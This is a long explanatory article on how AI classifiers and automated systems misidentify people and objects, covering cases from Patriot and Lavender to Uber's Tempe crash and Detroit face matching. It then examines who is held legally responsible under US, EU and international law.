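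The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Engineers had written the criteria by hand, so this misclassification came from a faulty rule rather than from shortcuts in training pictures. Someone could have found the fault before the war by running recordings of friendly jets on landing approaches through the software.

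On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. On those figures, 2 of the 11 objects that the batteries fired at were friendly aircraft. That share was high because enemy missiles were so rare; the two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 coalition flights. The board recommended giving operators more control over what had been a largely automatic system.

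### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked people as targets during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a machine-learning program that scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. At its peak, they said, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

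The officers said staff had checked several hundred of the marked people by hand before the army adopted the list, and found that about 90% were linked to militant groups. This suggests that the reported 10% error rate applied to the people marked, not to everyone screened. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. They might have been police officers or civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, or people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone. One source said the training data had counted some civil-defence workers as militants, so the program would have learned to mark others like them.

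According to the officers, the rules for using the list let these errors through. Staff lowered the score required for a target when commanders wanted more targets. A reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could reveal that the program had marked a woman, but not that it had marked the wrong man. Forces then often struck the man's home at night, sometimes after he had left. Those strikes failed because the information about his location was out of date, even if the program had identified him correctly.

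The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law.

The two accounts agree that software combined records about individuals, but conflict over whether it scored people and how carefully analysts checked the results. The officers were anonymous but described their own work in similar terms. The military's reply describes its required procedures but gives no figures for how long analysts spent or how many names they rejected. No outsider has examined the program or the target files. If the officers are right, the independent examination that the military describes was missing.

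### Maven in Syria and Somalia

American forces used Maven in a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was focused on his compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

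The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people were wrong about who was inside. The published account doesn't explain why the commander considered the vehicle a threat. Watching it longer might have shown where it was going, but the special forces on the ground may have felt they had no time to wait.

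Shabibi's study for Airwars, published in November 2026, tries to look beyond single strikes. It uses Airwars' own records of reported strikes and casualties to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
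|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

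The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), is weak evidence that the underlying risk increased. With numbers this small, a difference at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed.

The comparison can't show that Maven caused any of the increase, as Shabibi acknowledges. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain both the larger number of strikes and the greater harm per strike.

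The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven. The special operations troops Kraus describes disconnected the software in its first months, so the "after" period probably includes strikes that did not use it, which would make any effect of Maven harder to detect. Even a better classifier could increase civilian deaths if it led commanders to strike more often, and finding more targets was one of the program's aims.

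Bot Mutiny cites Manson's book, which reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia. Shabibi writes that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, so its terrain should have been less new to them than most.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures for Somalia. Testing the claim would require the Pentagon to release records showing which strikes used Maven. Researchers could then compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

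### How often was the classifier at fault?

A classifier clearly gave a wrong label in only one of the six cases, the Patriot shootdowns.

| Case | Main source of the mistake | Did a classifier give a wrong label? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew misread correct instruments | No |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | The classification criteria were too broad | Yes |
| Barisha, 2019 | Not established; people apparently misjudged who was in the vehicle | Apparently not |
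| Kabul, 2021 | Staff misinterpreted what they saw | No |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Disputed: scoring errors and rules that allowed hasty checks | Yes, according to the officers |
| Minab, 2026 | A database entry was out of date | None reported |

These six cases can't be used to estimate an error rate for classifiers. The *Vincennes* crew had to identify the type of aircraft themselves, and Maven played no part in Kabul, so those two cases don't show how reliable classifiers are. All six are also famous because they killed many people, embarrassed a government or attracted a determined reporter, so a list like this would probably omit a drone that destroyed an empty tractor after a false alert.

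Armed forces may not know whether AI was used in a particular strike. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student, died in one of the American air strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, had said that computer vision helped the military find threats at the time, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Centcom first told Airwars that there was no indication AI had been used in targeting the strike that killed al-Rawi. It later said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that Moore had linked to AI.

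Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and found that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Such an assessment could confirm al-Rawi's death without establishing whether software had flagged his location. The known cases therefore can't show how often classifiers cause wrongful strikes, but eliminating all classifier errors would not have prevented the attacks on the school in Minab, Iran Air 655 or the Ahmadi family.

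## Who answers for misidentification outside war?

Centcom could not say whether AI had helped choose the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi. Civilian misidentifications usually leave a fuller record, because crash investigators, inspectors general and courts can demand alerts and logs. In the cases below, which involve school cameras, cars and face-matching software, a person was supposed to check or monitor the machine. Who was held responsible for the mistake depended partly on whether the law covered only that person or also whoever had designed the check.

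### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a lift home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert, a program that searches the school's camera footage for guns, raised an alert about him. About 20 minutes later, police officers with guns drawn ordered the four boys to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them.

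By then, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police officer assigned to school safety had already reviewed the alert and cancelled it. They did so by 7:06, according to the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026 and summarised in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the four students allege that the alert had a confidence score of 90% and that Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the image and approved it before sending it on.

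Police came because the school's principal reported the alert separately. At 7:17 she contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The complaint says she sent him a screenshot of Allen holding the bag, which would not have shown whether anyone had cancelled the alert. Under the district's protocol, principals receive alerts only for awareness, and the safety office decides whether to call the police.

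WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports the students' claim that she overrode the cancellation, but she told Maryland's Inspector General for Education that she noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that anyone zooming in on the picture on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture and didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

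The explanations of the software's mistake conflict too. An Omnilert spokesperson said the bag looked like a gun because of the lighting on it and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag, had triggered the alert. Neither account mentions the obvious test of editing out the bag and running the image through the software again.

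False alerts were routine. The Banner reports thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* goes slightly too far in treating the other 99% as false positives, because some alerts that need no police response may still involve a gun. The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023) cites an Omnilert spokesperson who said the software had found guns at customers' sites in show-and-tell sessions and TikTok challenges. The students' lawyer puts false positives at 12 a day across the county. With 9,500 cameras, that is one per camera roughly every two years. Guns are so rare at schools that even this low rate leaves staff dismissing nearly every alert.

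Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more guns. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. Omnilert says missing a real gun is the worst outcome, so it alerts trained people to anything that could be a gun.

Omnilert and the superintendent said after the incident that the system had worked as designed. That is true of the alert and the cancellation, but the design also included a list of 15 recipients and a cancellation message that was easy to miss. The district had chosen to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert. If the safety office had reviewed alerts before anyone else saw them, the principal would have had nothing to forward. Reviewing alerts first would also delay warnings about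 real guns. In this case, the delay would have been about two minutes.

The district promised retraining and counselling and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts. It had told investigators that it trained administrators before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove this. Allen went into therapy and, his grandfather said, avoids the benches where police detained him.

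The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the head of school safety (who had helped cancel the alert) and police officers. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* lists claims of unreasonable search, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. The students want damages and an order barring the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. Their lawyer says in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* that the suit also includes a product liability claim, the kind used to make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. No court has ruled on the allegations. In the United States, police officers sued for violating constitutional rights can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right.

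All four students are Black, and the suit alleges civil rights violations. The inspector general found no bias in the software's alert. Allen's grandfather doubts that the principal or the officers would have treated white students the same way, and the finding doesn't settle that question.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

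| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
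| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time its label for her changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, although she was walking steadily across the road the whole time. A program that kept her earlier positions could have predicted the collision even if it had labelled her an unknown object throughout.

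When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from her and travelling at 44.6 mph. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had only about half that distance left.

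The software then waited one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software was supposed to recheck the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't warn her that the delay had begun. If the collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

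Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television programme near the bottom of the centre console, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking in that direction. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors.

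Uber had removed several other safeguards. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed distracted operators. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two companies considered the systems incompatible. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so those results are a best case.

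Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the county attorney who had reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. She received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms within weeks of her death, so no civil jury decided how much the company was to blame.

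The NTSB's findings could not have filled that gap. The agency investigates accidents to prevent new ones, not to assign legal blame, and federal law bars parties from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Some changes did come during the investigation. Uber's software began keeping an object's tracking history when its label changed, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and a second operator returned to the car.

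### Tesla's share of a crash in Florida

A jury divided the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. He dropped his phone and looked for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

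Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had overstated what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others.

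Tesla said it would appeal the verdict. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it or order a new trial.

The plaintiffs' case against Tesla concerned Autopilot's design and warnings, including how the company dealt with the predictable risk that drivers would trust the system too much. The jury could reach its verdict without finding that Autopilot had mislabeled anything. A similar argument was available against Uber, whose software also depended on an operator who had little to do for long periods. The two outcomes differ partly because a prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury can decide on the balance of the evidence and assign each party a percentage of the fault. One verdict does not bind other juries, and a case in which the driver had not touched the accelerator might end differently.

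The plaintiffs in the Florida case struggled for years to get data that the car had recorded around the time of the crash. They eventually hired an expert, which few injured people could afford, and the expert recovered the data from the car's computer.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit rule

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a shop. He was not there when the watches were stolen. Investigators had used facial recognition software to compare a blurry still from the shop's security video with a collection that included driving-licence photographs. The software returned an old picture of Williams as one of the possible matches.

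Face-matching software searches for the pictures most similar to the one submitted, so it can return candidates even when the culprit isn't in the collection. Suppose a collection holds a million photographs and the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000. A single search would produce about ten innocent candidates, all of whom look like the culprit. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, said in 2020 that if officers relied on the software alone, it would misidentify people about 95% of the time.

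The report police received said the match was an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked Williams, and that was enough for a warrant. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

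The contractor's choice added little evidence because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and she was judging the same resemblance. An actual witness can make the same mistake. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The software had matched her old police photograph to video footage, and the victim had then picked her out of a line-up. Prosecutors dropped that case too.

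Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Before putting a matched person in a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime, such as phone location data or a fingerprint. The settlement also required training on the technology's errors and an audit of earlier cases in which police used face matching to obtain a warrant. A federal court could enforce the terms for four years.

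This is one of the clearest rules anywhere on how to justify acting on a label. It requires evidence about where the suspect was or what he did, which a better picture comparison can't supply. But the rule binds only Detroit. The warning on the original report also shows that officers can ignore a written limit if nobody enforces it. The city paid, so local taxpayers bore most of the financial cost of the mistake.

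### The EU's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In remote biometric identification, software identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The rule doesn't apply to software that only confirms someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

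The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. A wrong match is most likely to lead to detention in these areas, so the protection depends heavily on how widely governments use the exception. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed it to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for the Act's high-risk duties.

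Separate verification guards against one careless reviewer, but the Act doesn't require the reviewers to use different evidence, so a close resemblance could fool both. Article 26(10) is closer to the Detroit rule. When police search recorded footage, as they did in Williams's case, they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output. This limit would still apply if a government dropped the two-person check for its police. The Act doesn't specify how much other evidence is enough, and police might offer a line-up built around the match as the extra evidence.

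Article 14(5) would not have applied at Kenwood even if the school had been in Europe, because a gun detector labels an object and doesn't identify anyone. A similar rule might still have helped, depending on its wording. Requiring two people to believe the alert would not have been enough, since an Omnilert employee and the principal both did. Requiring both to have the authority to confirm it would have excluded the principal. The rule would also need to let an authorised reviewer's cancellation override anyone else's confirmation.

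The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It covers a police force that uses an army's face-matching software to look for a burglar, but Article 14(5) does not apply if the army uses the software only to find enemy commanders.

### Software defects under EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless, so an injured person doesn't have to show which engineer made what mistake.

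A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. One wrong label doesn't automatically make a classifier defective, since no classifier is always right, but a car that discards a pedestrian's path whenever it changes her label would be much easier to call defective. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates, or from a missing safety update, if these are within their control.

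The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to establish. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. It must make the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

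In cases involving complex software, the court must also presume a defect or its link to the harm if the injured person shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it despite the disclosure. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. Suppose an automated car brakes late and hits a cyclist, and its logs show that it gave the cyclist five different labels in four seconds. The cyclist would not have to explain how the network produced those labels. Expert evidence that the changing labels probably caused the late braking could be enough to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

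The directive also treats shared blame differently from the Florida jury. If a defect and a driver's carelessness together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes the bystander full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the driver. On the Florida figures, the manufacturer would owe $129 million instead of $43 million, although European courts usually award much smaller sums and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. A manufacturer's liability can fall if the injured person was also at fault, as Herzberg arguably was for crossing away from a crosswalk.

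The directive would do little for Williams, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not a night in a cell. Students who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after an armed search might qualify, but they would still have to show that the gun detector was defective. Its maker would reply that the detector had sent a doubtful image to people for review, as promised. Whether it was defective might depend on whether the maker should have foreseen that someone reading alerts on a phone would miss the cancellation.

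People whose harm is not covered by the directive need another legal route, such as a claim against the police or under data-protection law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some of those cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

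## Who answers when a military system misidentifies a target?

Under the EU's new rules, a cyclist hit by an automated car will be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The family of a truck driver killed by a missile has no comparable claim. The family could try to hold responsible the people who chose the target, the company that supplied the software or the state that fired, but the law requires different proof against each, and some of them are immune.

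Suppose a classifier labels a truck carrying drainage pipes "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.93. An analyst confirms the label after 20 seconds. A legal adviser reads the file and says that an enemy rocket launcher is a lawful target. A colonel orders the strike, and the missile kills the driver. Everyone who approved the strike believed the truck was a launcher. Three years earlier, an engineer at a software company had assembled the classifier's training images, which included no trucks carrying pipes.

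### The analyst's mistake

To convict the analyst of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove what the analyst knew or intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", a phrase ICC judges have read to mean virtual certainty.

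Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it removes the mental element that the crime requires. The analyst's mistake removes that element, because someone who believes she is helping to destroy a launcher does not intend to attack a civilian truck. The article doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, so it also protects a careless analyst.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime outside the ICC. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites a 2003 judgment in which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Red Cross takes the same view in its study of customary law. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, reads the case law as accepting recklessness only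 under specific conditions. The difference matters most if the analyst knows from the test results that only 18% of flagged vehicles are launchers.

| What the analyst knew | If recklessness is enough | Under Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| She was sure it was a launcher and had checked carefully | No crime | No crime |
| She was sure it was a launcher but had not checked properly | No crime | No crime |
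| She knew it was probably harmless and approved it anyway | War crime | Probably no crime, because she was not virtually certain |
| She knew it was carrying pipes | War crime | War crime |

A prosecutor also needs a court with jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a case there over an American strike in Iran would need either Iran's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction or a referral from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. American military courts could try the analyst, but Kumar reports that the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The military's criminal code also lists no specific war crimes, so prosecutors would have to use ordinary offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, considers those offences poorly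 suited to targeting decisions.

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), a blog post, suggests Article 92 of the code, which covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that she meant to hit a civilian. The charge would work against the analyst if a written procedure told her to search delivery records and she didn't. If the procedure gave her one picture and 20 seconds, she may have done everything her job required, and the fault would lie with whoever designed the job.

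### The colonel and the legal adviser

The colonel shared the analyst's mistaken belief, so a charge that he intentionally attacked a civilian truck also fails. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on command responsibility instead. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

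The "should have known" standard is much easier to prove than intent, but it applies only to crimes that subordinates commit. An analyst who made an honest mistake has committed no crime, and neither has the classifier, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Article 28 might apply if the colonel learned that his analysts were approving vehicles they knew to be harmless and did nothing about it.

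Commanders have wider duties under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which require them to prevent, suppress and report breaches of the law of war, including breaches that are not crimes. The Cove bases a commander's responsibility for AI recommendations on these articles. It adds that Australian commanders must answer for recommendations they did not build or review and cannot fully audit, and that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet define the standard they must meet. A colonel who sets up a 20-second review of labels that are usually wrong has arguably failed in these duties, but would probably be disciplined rather than prosecuted.

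The legal adviser correctly answered the question she was asked. To convict her at the ICC of assisting a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody committed one and that she gave her advice to make it easier. Her superiors could discipline her for not asking how anyone had checked the label. Unless the file contained an obvious warning, that claim usually fails because lawyers in a targeting cell rely on intelligence staff for the facts.

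American forces usually handle a mistaken strike through an administrative inquiry called a 15-6 investigation, after the army regulation that governs it. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that the investigating officer gathers statements and records and can recommend discipline or payments. Evidence of a crime must go to criminal investigators. The Pentagon said in March that a general from outside Centcom would lead the inquiry into the Minab strike. A review of more than 200 earlier investigations, on which the article draws, found that the military rarely sought information from survivors or visited the site of a strike.

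Such inquiries have seldom led to serious punishment. In 2015, American aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military concluded that some of its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that the strikes were not war crimes because the term typically applies only to intentional acts. Kumar describes the resulting discipline as minimal.

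The review of the 2021 Kabul strike found no violation of the law. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. The Navy also punished nobody after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, and the ship's captain later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command.

### The engineer and the company

The engineer who left out the pipe trucks did so years before the strike and knew nothing about the driver. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and her work may have preceded the war. A claimant alleging negligence would have to show that a reasonable engineer would have included such trucks, or that she knew about the omission and concealed it.

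Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* calls this delay "temporal accountability collapse", a phrase it attributes to the legal scholar Laurie Blank. It argues that by the time someone dies, the causal link to the original human mistake is already obscured. Good records would make the link easier to see. If the company has kept the training pictures, an investigator can check them for pipe trucks and test how the classifier labels new pictures of them.

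Records would not settle how much blame the engineer deserves, because other people could have found the error later. The army could have tested the software on local traffic, and the unit could have stopped using it after earlier false alarms. A court might decide that these later failures were the main cause of the death, rather than the engineer's choice of pictures. The delay between her choice and the death therefore weakens the case against her, but it can strengthen the case against anyone who kept using the software after seeing it fail.

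The driver's family could claim that the company sold a defective product. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned because he couldn't escape a crashed helicopter, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many such claims. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers known only to the company.

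The family might argue that these conditions don't fit a classifier. The army may have specified how many launchers the classifier should detect, but nobody specified that it should treat long parallel tubes as a launcher. The company would reply that the army had approved the training method and test results. The company's position would be much weaker if it had hidden bad results, though the family would need its records to prove that, and the government could try to withhold them as state secrets.

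An article in Foreign Policy In Focus describes how each party can point to another as responsible. Palantir can say that it only supplies the platform, the Pentagon can say that software only supports decisions, and an operator can say that the data arrived already ranked. All three statements can be true. The contract between Palantir and the Pentagon can settle who pays whom for bad data, but it doesn't determine what either owes the people a strike harms.

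### What the families of Iran Air 655 received

Relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and several companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims.

The US government can be sued only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims against it, but not those arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. In Koohi v. United States (1992), families of people killed when the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down sued the government. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception applied even though Congress had not declared war, and that it made no difference whether the Navy had acted carefully or negligently.

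The court extended the protection to the companies. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military uses force against, even when it targets them by mistake. The families therefore never got a trial on whether Aegis was badly designed, although the Navy's investigation had shown that the system's large screens didn't display altitude.

The truck driver's family would face the same exception, and a second one that bars claims arising in a foreign country. A separate American law lets the military pay for some accidents abroad, such as a road crash, but not for harm caused by combat.

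The families of the Iran Air passengers eventually received money because Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. Under the law of state responsibility, soldiers' actions count as acts of their state. If an act breaches an international obligation, the state owes full reparation, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty.

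The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled on whether it could hear the case. By then the families of the 248 Iranian victims had waited more than seven years. The United States agreed to pay them $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage earner killed and $150,000 for each other victim. It expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability.

State responsibility still requires a breach of international law, which a mistaken strike doesn't prove by itself. The claim over the pipe truck looks strong, since a 20-second look at a label that is usually wrong falls well short of doing everything feasible to verify the target. But the family can't take the claim to the International Court of Justice. Their government would have to do so, and both states must have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

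Iran based its 1989 application on aviation treaties, which don't cover a strike on a truck or a school. It has also brought cases against the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty, but Washington announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty. Iran would therefore struggle to bring the Minab strike before the same court.

### The UN finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. Its members are independent experts appointed through the UN Human Rights Council. They interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video, according to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

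"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. The finding is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use the mission's evidence in a later case.

The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It found no evidence of military use. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not adequately verify it. The mission considered this more than negligence because the United States struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

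The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed the outdated database entry instead. Both accounts could be true if planners believed a commander was inside a building they already thought was military. But any new intelligence about the site would also have given them a reason to re-examine it.

Awareness of the risk is the hardest part of the finding to prove against an individual. According to the officials, the people who approved the strike believed the site was military. Someone who has no doubts about a target is careless rather than reckless. The American military as a whole knew more, since one of its analysts had noted the changes to the site in 2019. But a criminal court would have to find one person who knew about the risk and went ahead.

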